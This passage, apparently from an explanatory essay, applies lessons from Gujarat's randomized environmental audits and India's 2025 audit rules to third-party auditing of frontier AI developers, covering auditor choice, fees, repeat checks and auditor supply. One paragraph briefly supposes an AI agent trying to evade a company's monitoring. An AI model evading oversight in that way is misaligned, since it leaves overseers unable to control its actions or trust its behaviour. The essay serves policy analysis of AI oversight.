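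A review by India's national auditor, the CAG, gives some reason for doubt. In every case it checked, the noise samples came only from the daytime, although the legal limit differs at night. The board had not raised this with the auditors. In January 2022 the government said it would consider making the audit reports public.

Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, held wide consultations on versions of the scheme but kept their existing rules, under which factories certify their own compliance. Unlike Gujarat, they had no court order requiring audits and no established auditors to assign.

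In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors nationwide. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, so it isn't clear how far companies will lose their choice of auditor. The agency in charge must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't include repeating their measurements. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

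The ministry chose the National Productivity Council in March 2026 to run the scheme for five years, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. On May 26 the council was still telling would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon.

### Applying the result to AI auditors

In Gujarat's old system, companies hired their own auditors to carry out legally required audits, as they will in Illinois from 2028. Gujarat's auditors also had to be certified, faced a limit on consecutive audits and could be removed, yet they still misreported on a large scale. Similar safeguards may therefore not be enough to prevent misreporting by AI auditors.

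AI auditors won't necessarily behave as badly. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have a stronger incentive to be accurate in a market with a few well-known firms, because each has a reputation to protect. METR, for example, has publicly disagreed with Anthropic while depending on it for access. But the researchers add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight. AI audits selling for less than the testing should cost would be a warning sign.

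A law modelled on the trial would have a public agency choose the auditor, set the fee in advance and send a second team to repeat some of the work. The developer could still pay, as Gujarat's factories do, as long as it couldn't pick the auditor or negotiate the fee. Penalties would matter too, because a developer that risked nothing from a bad audit result might ignore it. The dirtiest factories cleaned up because the board could shut them down.

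Repeat checks would suit tests with a clear score. Suppose an auditor reports that a model solved 10% of 100 hacking tasks, and a second team finds 30% on another 100 of the same kind, using the same model version, tools and token cap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 31 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the auditor had reported 25%, the 5-point gap could easily be chance. The Gujarat researchers could detect small biases by averaging over many factories, but ten frontier developers with two audits each a year would provide only 20 audits. The second team would do better to repeat a sample of the tests in every audit than to redo a fifth of the audits in full.

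Many judgements about AI risk can't be checked this way. Two teams can measure the same chimney's emissions with the same kind of instrument and compare the results with a legal limit, but no instrument measures whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI agent that was trying to evade it. If two teams disagreed, nobody could be sure which was right. Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm, because they would earn more by predicting the second team's answer than by reporting an unusual concern.

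Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and they offered to audit more factories than the new scheme covered. A draw for a frontier developer might include only METR, Apollo Research and a few others, and fewer still could test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The developer could guess which auditor it would get and might already have worked with all of them. A new auditor would need months to understand the company's systems. Where getting to know a client is expensive, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

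An agency could instead choose a qualified auditor itself. The company would still have no choice, but officials could favour a lenient auditor or give in to lobbying. Gujarat's software prevents this by selecting the auditor at random.
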